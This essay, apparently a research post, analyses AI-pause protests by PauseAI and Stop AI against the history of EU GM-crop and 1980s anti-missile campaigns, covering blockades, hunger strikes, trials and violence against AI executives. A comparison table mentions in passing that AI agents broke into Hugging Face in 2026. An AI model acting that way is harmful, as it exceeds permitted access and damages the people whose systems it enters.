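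The rally can only have persuaded a few members of the public directly. Some people crossing Place du Luxembourg may have taken a flyer, but even if every protester had converted one of them, no poll could detect the effect on European opinion. The Tea Party study's figure of 12 votes per protester can't be applied to the 100 protesters in Brussels, because the Tea Party rallies involved about 0.16% of the American population on a single day and had national publicity. The same share of the Brussels region alone would be about 2,000 people.

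Recruitment is the most plausible way for a protest this small to have an effect, because it doesn't depend on impressing anyone in power. At the Tea Party's rate, 100 extra protesters would produce about nine organisers, and for a group with no Belgian branch, even two or three would have been valuable. The Belgian branch and the group of volunteer lawyers did form soon afterwards, but this may have been entirely due to the training, since the participants had spent two days together before the protest. PauseAI could find out whether rallies bring in lasting members by asking at each one who is there for the first time, and checking six months later how many of them are still active.

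## What do earlier campaigns against GM crops and nuclear weapons show?

European protesters have asked governments to halt a technology before. In the late 1990s they opposed genetically modified (GM) crops, and the EU stopped approving new ones for more than five years. In the early 1980s far larger crowds tried to keep new American nuclear missiles out of Western Europe. The missiles arrived anyway, and the treaty that removed them came four years later.

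### How the EU stopped approving GM crops

Scientists make GM crops by altering a plant's genes directly, for instance so that maize produces its own insecticide. Farmers first planted them widely in the second half of the 1990s, mostly in the United States. Under EU rules dating from 1990, companies needed approval to sell such a crop in Europe, and if one country objected to an application, the others had to vote on it.

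Environmental groups had criticised genetic modification since the 1980s, but few people took an interest. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but officials had insisted for years that beef was safe, so people now had reason to doubt what they said about GM food. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) cites surveys in which opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 28% to 53% in Belgium. In the Netherlands it rose only from 22% to 25%.

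Supermarkets gave way quickly to the campaign against GM crops. In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 nearly every large chain in Europe had followed. A few big supermarkets dominated the market and competed on the quality of their food, so none wanted to be the last to sell GM products. They could also buy ordinary soya and maize from other suppliers, so switching cost them little. Farmers outside the EU then avoided GM seed in case European buyers refused the harvest.

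Meanwhile, campaigners slowed the approval system. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped sympathetic governments, such as Austria's and Denmark's, find scientific papers and experts. Officials used this help to object to applications or ask companies for more data, and in 1998 there were so many questions that approvals stopped. GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), a chronology from a campaign site, dates the last approvals for GM food to April 1998 and the last for living GM plants, two varieties of carnation, to October 1998.

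In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers negotiated for 20 hours over new GM rules. *EU agrees on tougher GM food control* (Castle, 1999) reported that France wanted a formal moratorium, but ministers rejected the idea after Britain objected that it would be illegal. The Council's lawyers agreed with Britain, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. So France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. Seven more governments promised not to authorise any GM product until it had been shown to do no harm to health or the environment. Both declarations appear in the Danish Parliament's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999).

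The result was a de facto moratorium, in which officials withheld approvals although no law imposed a halt. The Commission could eventually have approved crops itself when ministers were deadlocked, as it did in 2004, but for five years it chose not to overrule 12 of the 15 member states. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call the moratorium a political decision. A diplomat told Castle that there would be a moratorium, but that governments could not say "we are not going to apply the law".

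### The trade dispute and the national bans

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been one from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the American government's trade office (USTR), the panel found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that several countries had, without properly assessing the risks, banned products the EU had already approved.

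The ruling came too late to have much effect. DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* (2004) reported that the Commission had approved imports of a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reported that the Commission called the ruling obsolete. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade, then agreed to suspend the proceedings. The case is still officially pending.

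Ending the moratorium did not bring GM farming to Europe. Companies had already begun to invest less there, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) then let each country ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU had approved. By that October, 19 of the 28 members had asked to opt out, some for only part of their territory, according to *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* by the NFU, a British farmers' union. Belgium's request covered only Wallonia. When Mohorčich wrote, farmers in the EU could legally grow one GM crop, a type of maize, and Spain was the country growing it.

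The EU's rules on GM crops have only recently begun to loosen. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201 to treat some gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reported. Countries can still ban plants with more extensive changes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. In 1999 five governments asked for a suspension until the EU had better rules on labelling and tracing. The EU wrote those rules within a few years, but most of Europe still does not grow GM crops. People who worry that a temporary pause on AI would become permanent can cite this history.

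### Why the campaign succeeded

Protest alone does not explain the success of the European campaign against GM crops. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro) points out that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible effect. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) gives the structure of the food industry as a primary reason for the difference. European campaigners could press a few supermarkets, which could then press all their suppliers.

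Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, accepts this but thinks public opinion was the driving force. He doubts that European companies wanted the restrictions as protection against American competitors, since Europe had large biotech companies too and many farmers initially favoured GM crops. He also doubts that food scares created the opposition, since surveys from before the mad cow crisis found that most Europeans thought such uses of biotechnology harmful. The scares may have made people willing to act on an opinion they already held.

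*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) attributed the success to "peculiar circumstances" and predicted that changes in world farming would make it harder to sustain. The restrictions on cultivation, at least, have lasted much longer than that prediction suggested. But the circumstances were peculiar, since Europe had concentrated supermarkets, easy substitutes, a recent food scandal and a procedure that a minority of governments could block.

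Protest can also change decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology weakened the executives who supported the technology and divided their colleagues. Some companies then moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Work on the technology didn't necessarily stop, since a company could pursue it abroad.

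### A comparison written for AI protesters

In 2023 a participant in an Existential Risk Alliance summer research programme studied the campaign against GM crops to see whether protests could bring about a US-led AI pause within about five years. The participant spent 70 to 80 hours researching GM crops and another ten reading about social movements, and surveyed six historians. The author, who had taken part in several AI protests, chose GM crops because, like AI, they were new, lucrative and backed by powerful companies, and had never caused a disaster.

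Some of the findings were encouraging for the campaign to pause AI. The analysis found no protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, but small groups had attracted plenty of coverage, for example by dressing as superheroes and occupying the offices of the seed company Monsanto. Polls already showed that more than half of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI. But opponents of GM crops had allies in government, including Green parties in several countries, whereas no party in power wanted to pause AI. The author thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism and that a pause would be hard to achieve soon.

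The main advice was to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice. People can dispute the number in a slogan about a 10% risk, but the complaint that a few executives are gambling with everyone's lives gives them someone to blame. Stephan's account supports this. In European discussion groups about GM food, people seldom used the word "risk" and mostly raised moral objections.

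The author also suggested an alliance with artists, who were already suing AI companies over copyright. Allying with opponents of facial recognition or autonomous weapons seemed harder, because a pause on frontier models would not cover those narrower systems. The author opposed sabotaging the chip supply and cautiously favoured disrupting prominent AI events, but admitted that the research on disruption was mixed.

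A basic weakness of the comparison is that it relies on one campaign, chosen partly because it succeeded. A failed campaign might have had the same small protests and worried public, and the American campaign against GM crops largely did. The author acknowledges that GM crops mattered little to the balance of power between states and that European governments could restrict them without a treaty.

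Parts of the analysis are also out of date. The author judged the biotech lobby of the 1990s to be at least as strong as the AI lobby, citing more than $140m that biotech companies spent on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. The AI industry has since begun to spend on a similar scale. On the other hand, the author was unsure whether any politician supported a pause, and Bernie Sanders now does.

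### Expert agreement or public alarm?

A reader of a companion post on several other protest movements objected that AI campaigners could easily learn the wrong lesson from GM crops. Politicians who want to calm the public may restrict useful technology without dealing with the real danger. If protesters exaggerate, companies can correct them and appear to have science on their side. The reader thought campaigners should instead build expert agreement and study the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

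The author replied that people had also mobilised against those chemicals, and that the effect of public pressure depends on what worries the public. The author added that if politicians could reliably tell scientists from loud campaigners, they would not have adopted GM rules that the reader considered harmful. The reader conceded that mass pressure helps, but only if it grows out of scientific agreement and sends politicians to the scientists.

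The GM case supports both of them. Another reader pointed out that most plant scientists regard Europe's restrictions as a mistake, and the author agreed. Public alarm therefore produced a halt without expert agreement, but it did not make the halt sensible. That matters more for AI, because a badly designed pause could stop medical software while dangerous research continued. Campaigners can win a vote by alarming people, but they need experts to decide which training runs a treaty should forbid and how inspectors would find them. The campaigners have more eminent scientists on their side than the opponents of GM crops did, but scientists agree far less about AI than they did about the ozone layer by the end of the 1980s.

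### Millions against the missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The missiles were meant to counter the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach the whole region. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had urged a reluctant American government to respond to the SS-20, according to TIME's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles*. Many protesters nevertheless believed that Washington was forcing the missiles on its allies.

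In the United States, protesters backed a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* quotes her demand for an "immediate, mutual freeze" by both superpowers on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York for disarmament. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that most Americans supported the freeze and that the Democrats adopted it for the 1984 presidential election. The House of Representatives endorsed a version of it in 1983, but the resolution was not binding. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states the next year.

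The European protests peaked just before the missiles arrived. Spencer (1983), in *Millions protest deployment*, reported that more than two million people demonstrated in Europe and North America on 22 October 1983. Hudson (2023), a vice-president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, puts the London crowd at 400,000. About the same number marched in Brussels the next day under the slogan "no missiles". The slogan appears on a poster listed in the Marx Memorial Library's *Brussel, nationale betoging* (1983).

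Belgium had just under ten million inhabitants, so if the count is right, the marchers equalled about 4% of the population, more than the 3.5% that supposedly guarantees success. The first missiles reached Western Europe that November, according to CVCE's *Demonstrations during the Euromissile crisis (14 September 1985)*, and Belgium received its own in March 1985.

In December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become the Soviet leader in 1985, signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

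### Did the protesters help to bring about the treaty?

Historians still disagree about whether the movement changed policy. Wittner argues that it did, and the terms of the treaty are good evidence for his view. In November 1981 Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that "we got the idea" from her movement's banners, according to History News Network. Burt was chuckling and may have been exaggerating, but the proposal was partly an answer to the protests. Few people in Washington expected Moscow to accept it, and when Gorbachev did, Reagan could hardly reject his own offer.

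The opposing account credits American strength. ZNetwork quotes George Bush saying that Reagan's military build-up destroyed the Soviet Union, and that the Cold War would have continued if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". A narrower and more persuasive version of this argument holds that Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO had some to trade for them. If the marchers had won in 1983, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to dismantle its own missiles.

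An essay in a Macmillan book falls between these two views, arguing that the freeze movement had limited power but pushed American leaders towards a less confrontational approach to the Cold War. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) is more enthusiastic. It links the movement to a series of arms agreements and stresses that Soviet leaders also embraced the freeze.

These accounts can all be partly true. Protesters helped to get the zero option proposed, the missiles they opposed gave Moscow a reason to consider it, and Gorbachev accepted it. The companion post on protest movements reaches a similar judgement, rating the influence of protest at 20–40% for Reagan's move towards arms control but only 5–15% for the treaties that followed. It gives 30–50% for the GM moratorium. These figures are guesses, but it is reasonable to rate protest's influence higher for a regional halt than for a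 treaty between rivals.

### What carries over to AI

| | GM crops in the EU | Nuclear missiles in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could impose a halt | A minority of EU governments | Host countries could refuse missiles; a freeze needed both superpowers | The United States and China together |
| Commercial stakes | High for a few seed companies, low for shops and shoppers | Arms contracts, but no consumer market | Very high for the companies, their investors and many customers |
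| Visible accidents | None from GM food, but a food scare that people connected with it | None with these missiles, but everyone knew about Hiroshima | AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026; no mass deaths |
| Ease of verification | High: laboratories can detect altered genes | Moderate: satellites and inspectors can count missiles and bases | Mixed: large data centres are traceable, research is hard to police |
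| Rivalry between states | A trade dispute | Extreme | Strong, both commercial and military |

The GM campaign had an advantage that the AI campaign lacks. Nobody could sell a GM crop in Europe without approval, so five governments could stop the process by withholding their votes. A company needs no such permission to train a frontier model or release one in the EU, and the Council must vote in favour before it can open treaty negotiations. PauseAI's licensing scheme would require permission, but the group expects the scheme to come from a treaty. A law requiring approval before each release in Europe would be a smaller first step. It would not stop training abroad, but it would let sympathetic governments withhold approval. Data centres already need planning permission, so a de facto moratorium on them is easier to win.

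Europe's halt also did little to stop GM crops elsewhere. By Mohorčich's figures, the area planted with them worldwide almost tripled between 1998 and 2004, from 27.8 million to 81 million hectares. European shoppers who didn't want to eat GM food could still avoid it, but people who fear superintelligence would gain very little from a halt that applied only in Europe.

Pressure on customers would probably work less well too. A supermarket that gave up GM soya could still sell the same biscuits, but a software company that gave up frontier AI might fall behind its competitors. The 2023 analysis was sceptical about boycotts for other reasons, including that AI companies were not relying on making profits soon. That may be changing now that Anthropic has public shareholders, who will notice if customers leave.

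The missile protests are a closer precedent for a pause treaty, because their goal also required rivals to agree, which makes the exact demand important. In the 1960s the Soviet government rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze, fearing that it would leave the Soviet Union permanently behind. China could object for the same reason to a pause that preserved an American lead in AI. The zero option avoided this problem by leaving both sides with none of the missiles it covered. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the zero option than a pause at today's level would be, since neither the United States nor China has built a superintelligence yet.

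## Do blockades and hunger strikes help or harm the cause?

Most people who demonstrate for a pause march lawfully, but a minority block office doors, interrupt industry events or go on hunger strike because they think lawful marches are too easy to ignore. Research on other movements suggests such tactics can win sympathy for a cause's more moderate groups, but gives little reason to think they win support for the policy itself. Nearly all of that research concerns causes much better known than the campaign against frontier AI.

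### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

Anyone who joins a PauseAI demonstration promises to be peaceful and obey the law. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". It also rules out verbal aggression and offensive language, and tells participants to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. Under PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which also covers online forums, the group can ban anyone who makes threats and report them to the authorities. PauseAI is this cautious partly because many people dismiss its fears as crazy, and it asks members to be "extra careful to not look crazy".

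Stop AI's members, by contrast, break minor laws deliberately and openly. They have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices several times since 2024, and police have arrested some of them. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested and cited four members who held a sit-in at the company's headquarters (Katsuyama 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). A separate, lawful rally took place there the same day.

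Other activists have taken up similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. Pull the Plug, a group with about 300 members, marches and also disrupts events. That autumn a few of its activists entered a London hotel where a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to address a dinner. They unfurled a banner and shouted slogans until people wrestled them out of the room.

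A few weeks earlier, another member had climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and made a speech. According to Formosa Deportiva, the video received 153,000 likes on Instagram and the Washington Post picked it up. Her speech probably reached more people than most of the marches did.

### The trial over the OpenAI blockade

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it, in the blockade that led to a trial. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

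Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She argued necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. She hoped to have Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, questioned about the dangers of AI, and in November 2025 the public defender's office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage. The court threw out the subpoena a month later. Stuart Russell, who spoke at PauseAI's conference in Brussels, testified for her.

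In June 2026 the jury rejected her necessity defence and found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with the intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). Necessity is a hard defence for protesters to win because they usually had a legal way to make their point, and in this case the police had offered one a few feet away.

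Kaufmyn's lawyer says the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech, which would leave three convictions. The sentence was 14 days in jail, but each day served counted as two, so she had to serve only a week. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer planned to challenge the order to stay away, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began her jail term on 14 August.

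Kaufmyn's jailing attracted more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 supporters came to Stop AI's press conference on the morning she was due in court, and that Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. The Guardian covered her jailing, and other outlets repeated the story, including IBTimes UK, whose *Regain Your Humanity* said she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

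Kaufmyn had said beforehand that she would accept the consequences if they helped to spread her warning. By that standard, her week in jail was a success, but the coverage also included the prosecutor's view that protesters may not risk public safety to advance a cause. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports direct action, compared her to Rosa Parks. Parks broke the segregation law she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn broke ordinary laws on trespass and assembly to draw attention to something legal. People who already share her fear of AI are much more likely to accept the comparison.

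### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, another Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF.

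Michaël Trazzi, who now leads Stop the AI Race, held a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked Demis Hassabis to promise a pause if the other leading companies paused too, a demand Trazzi later repeated at his San Francisco marches. Trazzi stopped after a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped just over a week after him. Google DeepMind told the press that safety was a priority, but Hassabis did not make the promise.

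A hunger striker endangers nobody else and usually breaks no law, so the tactic should cause less resentment than a blockade. It shows extreme commitment, but commitment had little effect on the Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment. A hunger strike also puts little pressure on a company. A prisoner who refuses food can embarrass a government because the government is responsible for keeping him alive. Amodei had no such duty to a man on the pavement, so he could wait for the strike to end.

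### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was due to stand trial with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter. One of the group's leaders said that Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Its members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they contacted the company and the police.

On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Kirchner missed a court hearing that day, and the court issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. Police warned that he was potentially violent, but no attack took place. Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing in July 2026, and nobody has established what he intended. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him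 to get in touch.

Stop AI acted responsibly in raising the alarm about its own co-founder. But the lockdown made national news, and it was probably the first thing many readers had heard about the group.

### Violence in 2026 and how protest groups responded

On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and had written about his opposition to their companies. The suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, faces state and federal charges including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

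He had also used the online forums of two protest groups. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the group banned him after the attack. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when he learned that it would.

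Both groups distanced themselves from the attack within days. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told CNN that it was "the opposite of everything we stand for" (Duffy 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). PauseAI also argued that without peaceful groups to join, more frightened people would act alone. That is plausible, although this suspect had found two such groups and, if the charges are true, still acted alone.

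Stop AI said it had always been nonviolent and had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. The break may not have been complete. Reichstadter, the other co-founder, spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired about 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a new data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Two days after the attack, police investigated a shot fired from a car near Altman's home. They booked two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, which does not imply a political motive, although Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) presented the shot as a second attack by opponents of AI.

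Altman responded that much criticism of the industry came from "sincere concern" and asked everyone to calm their rhetoric. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some of the criticism "not necessarily responsible". His colleague Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers", though he softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks. The main political danger that other people's violence poses to peaceful campaigners is that opponents can use it to discredit arguments that have nothing to do with it.

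### How extreme groups affect moderate ones

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. He found that as the more radical black organisations became prominent, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. The radicals included Martin Luther King's organisation, so "radical" here means only more radical than the others.

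Radicals help the cause when they make the moderates look reasonable. A minister who would never have met PauseAI might do so if the alternative were talking to people who chain doors shut. But radicals can also harm the cause, because the public may see one movement and blame all of it for what a few members do. Governments may also respond by restricting everyone's protests.

In experiments on public opinion, the result depends on which group people are asked about. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Some protesters used extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, while others used milder ones. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, because they identified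 less with the protesters. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. Their existing political views made little difference.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested instead how a radical group affects support for a moderate group with the same cause. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. They varied the radical group's tactics or aims and kept the moderate group the same. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect.

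These results are compatible, since radicals can make themselves unpopular while helping a group that people see as separate. But both teams measured opinions shortly after people had read a description, so the results do not show how police, courts and companies respond to real disruption. The experiments also do not support violence, which reduced the vote for the protesters' side in Wasow's study of the 1960s.

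### The Just Stop Oil survey

Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the radical flank effect in a real campaign. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from the climate group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,741 British people just before the protests, and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks afterwards.

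The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The researchers then checked whether support had grown most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The table gives average scores on the survey's scales.

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Link with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | – |
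| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | Positive (p = 0.004) |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | Positive (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | Slightly negative, not significant (p = 0.19) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. The links with Friends of the Earth are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The researchers estimated that support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain an increase in support of about 0.02 points, or roughly a third of the actual rise. Even if the link is causal, the motorway protests may account for less than one percentage point of the 2.6-point increase.

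The link may not be causal either. COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference, ran from 6 to 18 November, so environmental news was widespread. Someone who read more of it could have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and more favourable to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, whereas a general effect of the news should have raised both. The reply is reasonable, but it cannot settle the matter without a comparison group that heard nothing of the protests. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

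The result on climate policy matters most for anyone who wants new laws. Support for climate policies rose, but not because of greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, and the researchers credit COP27. They also saw signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness, but not when they looked at changes over the two weeks.

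### Would it work for AI?

Before the motorway protests, 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. That figure may be inflated, but neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is anywhere near as well known. A contrast between radicals and moderates works only if people notice both and can tell them apart, and Social Change Lab suggests the effect may be strongest in large movements, where the distinction is clearer.

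A radical group can make another group look moderate even if neither is famous. In the experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, a short description of the two groups was enough. PauseAI could benefit in the same way from a news report that explained how its rules differ from Stop AI's. PauseAI wants to halt an entire industry's main work, but tactics mattered more than aims in those experiments, so it can still look moderate if it applies for permits and stays on the pavement.

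But news reports do not always make the distinction. After the attack on Altman's home, The Decoder first described the suspect as probably a follower of PauseAI and later added the group's denial. More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading, but KQED's headline was *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) also led with the arrests. Someone who saw only the headlines would not know that a lawful rally and a sit-in had taken place separately. The arrests may have won the protest more attention, but they made it harder to tell who was moderate.

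Blocking an office should at least annoy fewer people than blocking a motorway. Social Change Lab's earlier polling, done after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, found no negative effect on support for climate policies. The researchers speculate that this was because the blockades caused the public less direct disruption. Blocking OpenAI's entrance disrupts most people's day even less, which limits the backlash but also the attention a blockade can attract.

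Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, thinks radical outbursts can give moderates more credibility. He told Duffy that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people condemned its fringe. He was speaking a week after the attack on Altman's home, when the fringe was being widely covered in the press. That coverage made the movement more visible, but it would take much longer to tell whether it had gained any leverage.

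Campaigns that use civil disobedience also lose activists to prison. Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was stopping its protests. Its official reason was that the government had met its demand for no new oil and gas licences, but Index on Censorship reported that the imprisonment of key activists was clearly a major concern at the group's last march. Kaufmyn's week in jail was short compared with the months some British climate activists served, but Stop AI is small enough that losing even a few organisers to long sentences could end its campaign.

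PauseAI has little to gain from joining the blockades. If the radical flank effect works for AI, lawful groups benefit, and PauseAI could gain without risking anyone's arrest. If the effect is negative, a strict code of conduct is PauseAI's best evidence that the people chaining doors are not its members. Either way, PauseAI should hold its rallies well away from other groups' sit-ins, so that reporters can tell which group did what.

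## Have the AI protests changed anything so far?

The AI protests have won press coverage and helped a small campaign to organise. In Brussels, the Commission's president and the European Parliament have moved towards what the protesters want, but they had other reasons to. No government has imposed a pause. The most plausible success is a narrow one at Google DeepMind, which let a British government institute test a new model before releasing it, a few months after PauseAI campaigned over the company's failure to do so with an earlier model.

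### Coverage and recruits

Press coverage is the easiest result to link to protest, since a march has to take place before the press can report on it. The London march of February 2026 was small, with about 300 people, but PauseAI UK says that MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal all covered it.

It is less clear that such coverage makes readers curious. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often people searched online for the dangers of AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the release of ChatGPT, even around the open letter of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. PauseAI had been protesting for more than two years by then.

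PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose steeply in 2026, but the surges followed bad news: the Hugging Face attack in July and Jacob Coxon's warning in September. PauseAI UK expected something like this. It calls AI companies and the progress of AI its most effective marketing tool, and sees its own job as giving worried people something useful to do. It finds people easier to sign up for a conference with well-known speakers than for a march, so it advertises the conference and then invites the people who register to join the march. The protests therefore depend on earlier recruitment at least as much as they bring in new recruits.

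PauseAI UK estimates, very roughly, that attendance at its protests has doubled every seven months. In one future it describes, a march of a million people forces the prime minister to open talks on a pause. If attendance kept doubling every seven months from 300 people in February 2026, it would reach a million at the end of 2032. That is later than the range Fournes cited for AGI, so growth at this rate would be too slow.

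The group is counting on a serious accident to speed things up. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of that idea. Far more people signed up afterwards, but the November marches still drew hundreds at most.

Money is a constraint too. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and the international group had promised funding only until the end of June 2026. Soon after appealing for donations, the British group had raised about £5,000. It still marched in November.

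### Which warnings move the public?

Many people in Britain wanted strict limits on AI before the larger marches began. In January 2025, YouGov found that 60% of British adults favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. A PauseAI protest in London a few weeks later drew only about 20 people, so protest can hardly have created that majority. ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, paid for the poll, and people can agree to a ban in a survey without considering its drawbacks.

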